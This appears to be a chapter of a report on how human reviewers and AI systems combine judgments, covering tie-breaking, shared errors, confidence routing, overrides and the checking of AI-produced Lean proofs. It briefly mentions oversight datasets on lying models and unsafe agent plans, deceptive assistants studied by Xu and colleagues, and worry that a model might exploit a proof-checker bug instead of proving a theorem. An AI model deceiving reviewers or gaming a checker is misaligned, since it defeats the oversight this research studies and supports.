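In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyze an arrangement that takes less human labor than asking two people about every case. One person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When all three answer without seeing one another's answers, the result is always the same as a majority vote among them, because a third vote cannot change the outcome once two agree.

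Berger and colleagues' calculations agree with the weights above. When the AI is more accurate than the people, the arrangement can improve on it only if the gap in accuracy is small. Correlated errors narrow the range further, and if the people's errors are strongly correlated both with one another's and with the AI's, no combination of accuracies lets the arrangement beat both the AI and a majority of three people.

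The follow-up study, *Beyond AI advice*, compared the arrangement with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's answer and letting them decide. It used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In four of the datasets, dermatologists judged skin lesions or endoscopists judged growths in colon videos. In the others, people looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, classified the tone of beer and book reviews, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

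The researchers simulated tie-breaking by taking the answers that people had given without AI and working out the result for every possible pair of people on each case. Breaking ties was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5 points. In four datasets, the uncertainty interval for the gain included zero. Disagreements required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

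The advantage came from how the two arrangements settled disagreements. People who had formed an opinion before seeing contrary advice from the AI adopted that advice only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong.

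These figures also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. In 100 average cases, the first person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right on 21 of them. By the averages above, tie-breakers would settle about 15 of those 21 correctly, along with about 6 of the other 13. That makes 21 right answers, the same number as always following the AI. People who received advice would get only 17 or 18 right. On these rounded averages, breaking ties removes the loss caused by human review but doesn't improve on the AI alone.

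The averages combine datasets with very different results. Where people with advice did better than the AI alone, tie-breaking improved accuracy further. Where they did worse, it only narrowed the gap. Tie-breaking had its largest advantage over advice, 6.6 points, on the hotel reviews, where the AI alone was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. If the errors on those reviews were independent, a majority vote of two such people and the AI would be right only about 70% of the time. Following the AI alone would have been far more accurate.

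Tie-breaking also did worse than advice on some versions of the hotel-review task. People who saw the AI's verdict with a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tie-breaking arrangement. The statement led them to defer more often, which was the right policy for people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones.

How much tie-breaking helps depends on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five datasets where the same people had answered with and without advice, the researchers sorted them into low, middle and high performers. Compared with receiving AI advice, low performers gained 17 points when a high performer broke their ties, but lost about a point when another low performer did. The study therefore suggests reserving the most skilled and expensive experts for disagreements.

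The tie-breakers tended to be wrong on the same cases as the AI, even though they never saw its answers. When the AI and the first person disagreed, the tie-breakers were right in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the two rates should have been about equal. The first person had answered correctly in the cases the AI got wrong, which should have been a sign that those cases were manageable. The same tendency appeared in all ten datasets, so it did not arise merely from mixing easy tasks with hard ones.

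### People and models on oversight questions

Shi and colleagues measured the correlation directly on 3,957 questions about AI oversight. The questions came from eight datasets and covered six areas, including cultural facts, unsafe plans by AI agents, and signs that a model was lying. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments, and each committee's answer was the most common one among its three raters.

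The human committees' errors correlated at 0.41 with those of the AI models, while the errors of the two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, correlated at 0.60 with each other. Choosing the correct answer whenever either party had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy on the held-out questions with a human committee and a model, but 75% with the two models. The committees therefore offered more corrections than a second model did, even though they were not more accurate.

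The committees could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all the questions. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they could have corrected it on 21.7%, so shared errors removed about two fifths of the possible corrections.

Shi and colleagues then compared people who worked alone with people who had help from a model. They tested two kinds of help, both adapted from the study by Xu and colleagues. One was a list of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with this help and 62.5% without it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right.

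When the committees had Sonnet's help, the share of all questions on which they could have corrected its errors fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Based on the published percentages, the correlation between their errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62, roughly the same as the correlation between the two models' errors. The committees' accuracy barely changed, so an institution that tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss of nearly half the corrections they could have offered.

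With the other kind of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so the raters were mostly checking its work. People with either kind of help were also less likely to recognize when an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe. Those working alone recognized this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who worked on smaller questions.

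It is possible that the help did not cause these declines. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed. The raters were also members of the public recruited online. Domain experts might be better at spotting a bad suggestion, though they might also share more errors with a model that had learned from their field's literature. (Section 8 examines how an AI argument can persuade a reviewer to share the system's error.)

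### When nobody knows how good the system is

The voting weights depend on each party's accuracy, which may be unknown when a model is new or the task is unusual. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can safely learn from an AI system in such cases.

In Byun and Wilder's model, a person estimates a number, such as the effect that an experiment will find. She knows how her own estimates relate to the truth. She can easily learn how the AI's estimates relate to hers by asking it about many experiments, but to learn how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, she would have to run the experiments. Byun and Wilder look for a rule for using the AI's estimate that is guaranteed to do at least as well as ignoring it, for any level of AI quality she considers possible.

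Under their rule, the reviewer starts with her own estimate. She works out the AI's usual estimate when she gives that figure, and measures how far its actual estimate is above or below that. She then moves her own estimate by a small fixed fraction of the difference.

She may not know whether to raise or lower her estimate. Suppose she expects an effect of 10, and the AI's estimate is lower than it usually is when she says 10. If the AI's estimates mostly follow the true effect, the effect is probably below 10, and she should lower her estimate. But if the AI mostly shares her errors, its estimate tends to be high when hers is too high. Its low estimate then suggests that she has not overestimated this time, and she should raise hers. If she cannot rule out either possibility, either adjustment could make her estimate worse.

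Negatively correlated errors remove the conflict. If the AI tends to be low when she is too high, its low answer is a reason to lower her estimate, whether it reflects the truth or an error in the opposite direction to hers. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe adjustment exists whenever the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth. When the errors may be positively correlated, a safe adjustment exists only if

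γ < δ · *v*

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. The more errors they may share, the better the AI must be or the worse she must be herself. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation.

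A reviewer who knew how the AI's estimates related to the truth could use any information the AI added, even if their errors were positively correlated, because she would know in which direction to adjust. Records of past outcomes can show this relationship, so they are most valuable to institutions whose experts and systems tend to err together.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. These figures compare the sizes and directions of numerical errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the φ of 0.41 for right and wrong answers. Part of the ForecastBench correlation probably comes from events nobody could have foreseen, since a surprise makes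 every forecast wrong in the same direction.

They also tried prompts that asked the model to correct likely human errors or to reason differently from people. Most had little effect on the correlation. The most successful, a prompt to take a contrarian view, reduced the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. It also made the model's predictions of the experiments less accurate, but combining them with the human predictions reduced the squared error by 6.5% compared with the human predictions alone. Combining the model's ordinary predictions with the human ones reduced it by 2.7%. On ForecastBench, no prompt produced a gain of 1% or more.

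These results compare the pair with the person alone, so even a large gain would not show that the pair improves on a more accurate system. The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, for a hospital that knows its program's record but not its new radiologist's. If their errors were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the mathematics would support moving the program's numerical estimate slightly towards hers. On a yes-or-no question, however, the hospital can't make a small adjustment and has to choose between two answers.

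### Why experts and models err together

Reviewers and systems can make the same errors without exchanging answers. Berger and colleagues note that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. A language model also shares information with experts because it learns from textbooks, guidelines and research papers that they have read. If a textbook describes a disease mainly as it appears in men, a physician and a model may both miss it in a woman. Systems that read images can acquire experts' habits more directly. In one of the ten datasets in the tie-breaking study, the AI learned to recognize melanoma from features that dermatologists had marked on the training images.

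Some cases are hard for everyone. A blurred scan gives both the system and the reviewer too little information, and a shadow that looks like blood may mislead them both. Suppose that 20 of 100 scans are hard in this way. The system is right on 12 of the hard scans and 78 of the other 80, so it is 90% accurate. Each reviewer would be right on 8 of the hard scans and 72 of the others, making them 80% accurate. Suppose also that, within each group of scans, everyone's errors are independent.

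Across all 100 scans, the correlation between any reviewer's errors and the system's is 0.25, although nobody has influenced anyone else. A majority vote among the system and two reviewers is right on 87.8% of the scans, compared with 92.8% if their errors were independent. The vote adds nearly one right answer on the 80 ordinary scans but loses three on the 20 hard ones, because two people who agree on a hard scan are more likely to have been misled by the same shadow.

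The example also shows why a correlation measured across a mixed set of cases is a poor guide to any one kind of case. The eight datasets that Shi and colleagues pooled differ greatly in difficulty, which alone would produce some correlation, so the correlation between people's and models' errors within a single task may be lower than 0.41.

The remedy depends on why the reviewer and the system make the same errors. If the scan is blurred, a second radiologist will probably be misled too, and a repeat scan would help more. If the reviewer and the system have learned the same mistaken rule, a clear scan will not help, but a specialist from a different tradition might. Private information can help in either case. A physician who has examined the patient may know about a recent fall that the system has no record of, so she may be right about a scan that would mislead anyone who saw only the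 image.

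## Whether the reviewer is stronger where the system fails

A reviewer has private information when she has facts about a case that the system lacks, as when a physician knows that her patient fell last week. One such fact can justify overriding a far better predictor. In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts that a man will see a film on Friday, as he usually does. An observer who has just learned that he broke his leg should override the formula, however poor her other predictions are.

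The override is sound because the fact is certain, settles the question almost by itself, and is not in the formula. Such facts are rare, which is also why formulas omit them. If the man often broke his leg, whoever built the formula from his past Fridays would have noticed.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted the broken-leg example but warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find so many exceptions that they spoil more predictions than they correct.

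Suppose the formula predicts "cinema" every week and is right on 900 of 1,000 Fridays. On 5 of the 1,000, the man has a broken leg and stays at home. On another 45, the observer notices something else, such as heavy rain, but he still goes on 36 of them (80%). If she overrides the formula on all 50, she corrects 14 errors, 5 from the broken leg and 9 from the other Fridays, but introduces 36. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.8%. If she overrides it only for the broken leg, accuracy rises to 90.5%.

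The rain roughly doubles the chance that he stays at home, from 9% to 20%, but he is still much more likely to go than not. An observer who overrides the formula whenever a fact counts against its answer will therefore override it far too often.

### A known weak spot

A reviewer with no private information about a patient can still improve on the system by deciding only the kind of case where it is weak. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's head scans come from an old scanner. The program that checks the hospital's head scans for bleeding is right on only 50% of those and 94.4% of the rest, which makes it right on 90% overall. The radiologist is right on 80% of scans, whichever scanner was used.

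| | Old scanner (100 scans) | Other scanners (900 scans) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Radiologist right | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Radiologist decides on the old scanner's images only | 80 | 850 | 930 |

If she decides on the old scanner's images and the program decides on the rest, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. She reads the old scanner's images no better than any others, so her advantage there comes entirely from the program's weakness. It would disappear if the developer retrained the program to 80% accuracy on those images.

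The gain depends on her leaving the other scans to the system. She gets about 14 fewer right than the system for every 100 of those she decides herself, so taking over about 23% of them cancels the 30 extra right answers she gains on the old scanner's images.

The same calculation works for any number of kinds of case. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of cases of kind *i*, *a*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ the accuracy of the system and the reviewer on them, and *w*ᵢ the share of them on which the reviewer's answer counts. If nothing within a kind shows who is right, then

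change in accuracy = Σ *p*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ · (*r*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, use a model of this form to show when a person and an algorithm can outperform both of them working alone. If one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, they cannot, because every term in the sum then favours the same party. They also cannot if the person's weight *w* is the same everywhere, because the pair's accuracy is then an average of the two accuracies. When the system is the more accurate party, the exact condition, restated here for accuracy, is

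Cov(*w*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) > (*a* − *r*) · *w̄*

where *w̄* is the reviewer's average weight. The left side measures how far her answer counts for more on the kinds of case where she has the advantage. The right side is the price of involving her at all, which grows with the accuracy gap and with how often she decides. For the old scanner, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01. The difference is the gain of 3 points.

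Giving the reviewer more weight in the right places may still not be enough. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. The doctors correctly give their own view more weight on the second kind of patient (75%) than on the first (25%).

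| | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smaller differences:* first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Larger differences:* first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both halves of the table have the same averages and weights, but the doctors improve on the algorithm only in the lower half. In the upper half, their advantage on the second kind of patient is too small to make up for the weight they keep on the first kind.

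These results also raise a fairness problem. A person and an algorithm that together outperform either one alone cannot improve on the person's results for every kind of case. If they did, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every kind, and the person could add nothing. When kinds of case correspond to groups of patients, one group may see no benefit from the new system.

The system's weak cases can be hard for the reviewer too. Donahue and colleagues show that a reviewer and a system together can outperform either alone even when both do worse on the same kind of case, such as low-resolution images, provided one's performance falls much more than the other's. Their model assumes that such kinds of case exist, but does not assume that anyone can identify them. A label can show which images came from the old scanner. Where there is no label, reviewers may be able to use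 the system's confidence to identify its weak cases.

### Routing by the system's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot had given to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

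The AI system was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. People recruited online, who were not fact-checking specialists, rated the same sentences without AI. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

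They then let the people decide whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which happened on 280 sentences. (The figures in the middle column follow from the published ones.)

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People, majority verdict | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

People were 11 points less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than on the rest, while the AI was more than 30 points less accurate. Donahue and colleagues' result requires such a difference. Routing added about 30 right answers and took roughly 1,500 human ratings.

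Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 89.3% is probably somewhat too high for new sentences. But routing beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't require a threshold of exactly 62%. Routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the transcripts of deceptive assistants that Xu and colleagues studied, the AI's confidence didn't indicate when it was wrong, so it couldn't be used to choose which cases to route.

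The researchers next asked whether AI could help people on the sentences it was unsure of, where it was less accurate than they were. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth worked without it. The unassisted raters were individually right 67.3% of the time. Only raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly did better, at 73.3%.

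These raters were more accurate than unassisted ones when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (about 85%) but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. A plausible explanation is that a search can turn up useful facts even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and a rater who sees only the facts can reach her own conclusion.

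Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations with more people so they could combine several ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one, so some of the increase may reflect practice rather than the evidence they saw.

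A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. By then, the unassisted raters' individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The benefit of routing had grown slightly, but the benefit of assistance had faded. Routing gave 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters and 90.5% with the evidence added, almost no difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

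More skilled reviewers may therefore gain less from an AI's help and improve its results more. The study can't show how far this extends to experts, who might start at the level these raters reached. It also doesn't show how long the advantage lasts as systems improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro was old by 2026, and people may not be more accurate than a stronger model on any group of sentences.

### A fault that hid facts from a risk score

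Staff at the child-welfare hotline for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had something closer to Meehl's broken leg, because they could still look up facts that a software fault had left out of a risk score. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by converting county records on the family into a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is in the top range, the tool also displays a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

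After the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had been returning zeros for some of the facts about a family. This made some displayed scores too low or too high, usually by a little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown, and checked what staff had done in each case.

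Staff were more likely to investigate some families than others with the same displayed score, so they were not simply following the display. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as social workers accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second.

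The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff were somewhat less likely to follow mistaken flags, but they still followed most of them. They investigated 57% of the families whose displayed flag was a mistake, compared with 66% of all families with a displayed flag.

The fault did not strike at random, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found this in a later, more detailed study of the same hotline, their second paper titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared families with the same correct score, accounting for the month, the staff member and the type of allegation. Families whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as families whose score was displayed correctly. Among investigated families, those whose displayed score was too low had about 2.8 times the odds of being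 offered services or having an earlier case reopened.

These families were therefore in more danger than even the correct score indicated. The staff did more than undo the software's mistake, which they may never have noticed. Perhaps they heard something alarming on the phone and would have investigated whatever score the screen displayed. Whether or not they noticed the mistake, they had information the software lacked and acted on it, which is enough to make an override useful.

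Fogliato and colleagues found signs of the opposite for mistaken flags. A mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. Only 41 families were in this group, too few for a firm conclusion. But the pattern makes sense, because staff needed a supervisor's permission to override a flag but not a low score.

The staff were correcting a damaged tool, so the studies do not show that they would have improved on a working one. Their review was valuable because it protected against faults. A hospital or county that compares its experts with a system in a year without faults will miss this benefit, because the experts will have had no chance to use better facts than the system had.

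De-Arteaga and colleagues name some features of the hotline that probably helped. Staff could still see the full records and hear the call, and many had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. New staff who have only worked with a score might be less able to manage without it. The tool also didn't explain the score or show the facts behind it. If it had listed those facts, staff might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

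### Testing whether an expert knows something more

Before deciding who has the final say, an institution can check whether its experts have information that the system lacks. Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, but only one has a collapsed lung. A program that sees only the X-ray must give both the same answer. If a physician can tell such patients apart better than chance, she must know something that the X-ray does not contain, even if the program is more accurate overall.

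Two X-rays are practically never identical, so a first version of the test compared cases that were merely close. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace closeness with a definition based on what algorithms can do. They start with a class of models, which might be the eight best available programs or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable to that class if, within the group, no model's predictions *f*(*X*) have more than a negligible relation to the true outcomes *Y*:

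|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in the class

Alur and colleagues divide the cases into groups of this kind and check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcomes within each group. If they are, the expert is adding information that none of the models could supply. They also prove that the institution can use this information by fitting a straight line within each group that converts the expert's prediction into an estimate of the outcome. The average squared error of these estimates is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus a margin of 2α. If the expert knows nothing extra about a group, the fitted line is flat and her prediction doesn't affect the estimate.

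They applied the method to eight leading programs and three radiologists, who each judged whether 500 chest X-rays showed a partly collapsed lung. The majority verdict of five other radiologists counted as the truth. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists did about as well as the programs. But all eight programs reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their answers could not separate the patients in this group who had a collapse from those who didn't. Each radiologist could do so to some extent.

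The published rates are evidence against giving radiologists the final say on these 148 patients. The rates are consistent with 106 patients having a collapsed lung and 42 not having one, and these counts can be used to calculate what would have happened if each radiologist's answers had replaced the programs' answers.

| | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Right answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
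| Programs | | | 106 |
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Two of the radiologists would have gained one right answer each by answering "collapsed" for every patient, and the other would have lost nine. Alur and colleagues report a clear advantage for the radiologists because they measure accuracy with a correlation, which gives a score of zero to anyone who always answers "collapsed", even when that is right for 72% of the patients.

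The radiologists did add information, but like the rain in the cinema example, it rarely changed which answer was more likely. Before the first radiologist looks at one of these X-rays, the chance of a collapse is 72%. It rises to 79% if she reports a collapse and falls to 49% if she reports none. A hospital could use that difference to decide which patients need a further scan, but her opinion is of almost no use if the hospital can only keep or replace the programs' answer.

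The radiologists in this experiment had only the X-ray and no extra facts about the patient, but they apparently saw something in the image that the programs had missed. Alur and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower limit on what a physician who has examined the patient could add. However, the experiment measured accuracy against the opinions of other radiologists, which may favour people with the same training.

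A second experiment is closer to the broken-leg case. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game of solving puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm had 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, but not the photograph itself. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. But among photographs that the algorithm rated alike, people's guesses were still related to the outcomes.

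A model that could read the photographs might pick up whatever the people saw in them. Whether reviewers have information the system lacks depends on the system, so an institution has to repeat the test when it buys a new one or connects the old one to more data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* also doesn't cover cases where the prediction changes the outcome or determines who gets observed, as in bail decisions.

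### How people use what they know

A reviewer who has private information may not use it well. The tenth of bail judges who beat the algorithm had the same reports as their colleagues. When managers adjust company forecasts, the size of the adjustment is a rough sign of how much they think they know.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's prediction of demand for a product. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Staff usually need a reason to make a large adjustment, such as a promotion missing from the computer's data, but they can make a small one just because the figure looks slightly off. Optimism about sales would explain why upward adjustments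 helped less often.

Fogliato and colleagues review research on pricing and stock control, where overrides of automated systems also often lower overall performance but can help in particular cases. One study of price quotes for business customers found human judgment useful when a quote had unique or complex features. In another, store managers who changed automatic orders accounted for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system ignored. The managers were partly pursuing a different goal, so comparing forecast accuracy alone would have undervalued their changes.

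Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend to mix their own prediction with an algorithm's in a constant proportion, whether or not they have private information about the case. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarizes the result as people relying too heavily on the algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less.

On yes-or-no questions, a constant override rate means overriding the system in a random share of disagreements, which always lowers expected accuracy if the system is more accurate than the reviewer. With numerical estimates, giving the reviewer a constant weight can improve accuracy. If a manager's forecast is too high and the computer's is too low, their average may be closer to the truth than either. Donahue and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the pair's combined error on each kind of case lies between their individual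 errors, so their result against constant weights does not cover such cases.

Suppose a computer's sales forecasts are typically off by 10 units in ordinary weeks and by 40 in the one week in ten with a local festival, which its data don't include. The manager knows the festival dates and is typically off by 20 in any week. If the two sets of errors are independent and the manager's errors average zero, the average squared errors are as follows.

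| Forecast | Ordinary weeks | Festival weeks | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 100 | 1,600 | 250 |
| Manager alone | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Constant mix, 38% manager | 97 | 665 | 154 |
| Manager in festival weeks, computer otherwise | 100 | 400 | 130 |

The constant mix in the table is the best one possible, and it is more accurate overall than either the computer or the manager alone. But nearly all of its gain over the computer comes from the festival weeks, and in those weeks it is still less accurate than the manager alone, because 62% of the forecast comes from a computer model that doesn't account for the festival. If she replaced the computer's forecast with her own in festival weeks and left it unchanged the rest of the time, she would do better than the mix with a tenth of the work.

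## Which flaws experts can find in an AI argument

A manager who knows the date of a local festival can correct a sales forecast without asking how the system produced it. An expert without such outside knowledge may still find a flaw in the system's reasons, which can alert her to an error she would have missed by looking only at the answer.

Reading an AI's argument helps an expert judge its answer only if the flaws she can see are more common in arguments for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a program reports bleeding on a head scan and points to a bright area beside the skull. If a radiologist recognizes the bright area as a metal clip, she has a reason to doubt the report that she would not have had from the word "bleeding" alone. But if the program writes equally plausible paragraphs for its right and wrong answers, reading them doesn't help her tell the two apart and may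 even persuade her of a wrong answer.

An expert's chance of finding a flaw in an AI argument depends on the kind of argument. A computer can check a formal proof, and an expert can check an ordinary mathematical proof or a dose calculation one step at a time. An overall judgment, such as a diagnosis based on a dozen findings, has no single step that settles the question, and checking it takes about as much skill as making it.

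### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a program can check every inference. In Lean, one such language, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read, but volunteers checked it within a day. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared full confidence in the proof on four grounds:

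- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Programs can verify everything on this list except that the formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, which a mathematician has to judge. In this case the statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had vetted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

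Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Running several checkers with different code reduces the risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of correctness.

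A new result may have no vetted formal statement, so an expert has to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. The two can differ in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper may have a different meaning. Still, comparing statements is much less work than reading proofs. OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that an expert had to read twelve formal statements instead of a 249-page document.

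A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two did not match. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code is weaker because it sums a different series and so needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different argument.

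The theorem is probably true. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone building on a lemma from the paper still has to check that lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose into formal code, because resolving the ambiguities in the prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one lemma with one theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

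### Proofs that experts have to read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, so someone has to read the arguments to check the rest.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Step-by-step review can settle this kind of flaw, because anyone who can follow the calculation can redo the line. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes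 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae credits experts.

Checks by outside mathematicians took longer. One manuscript limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, a weaker result than the Riemann Hypothesis. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Alexander Dunn helped develop. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Dunn said on 22 October that he believed the manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. In late November, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, was still unchecked, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

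Even the manuscripts with Lean proofs needed some expert checking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (10 October 2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

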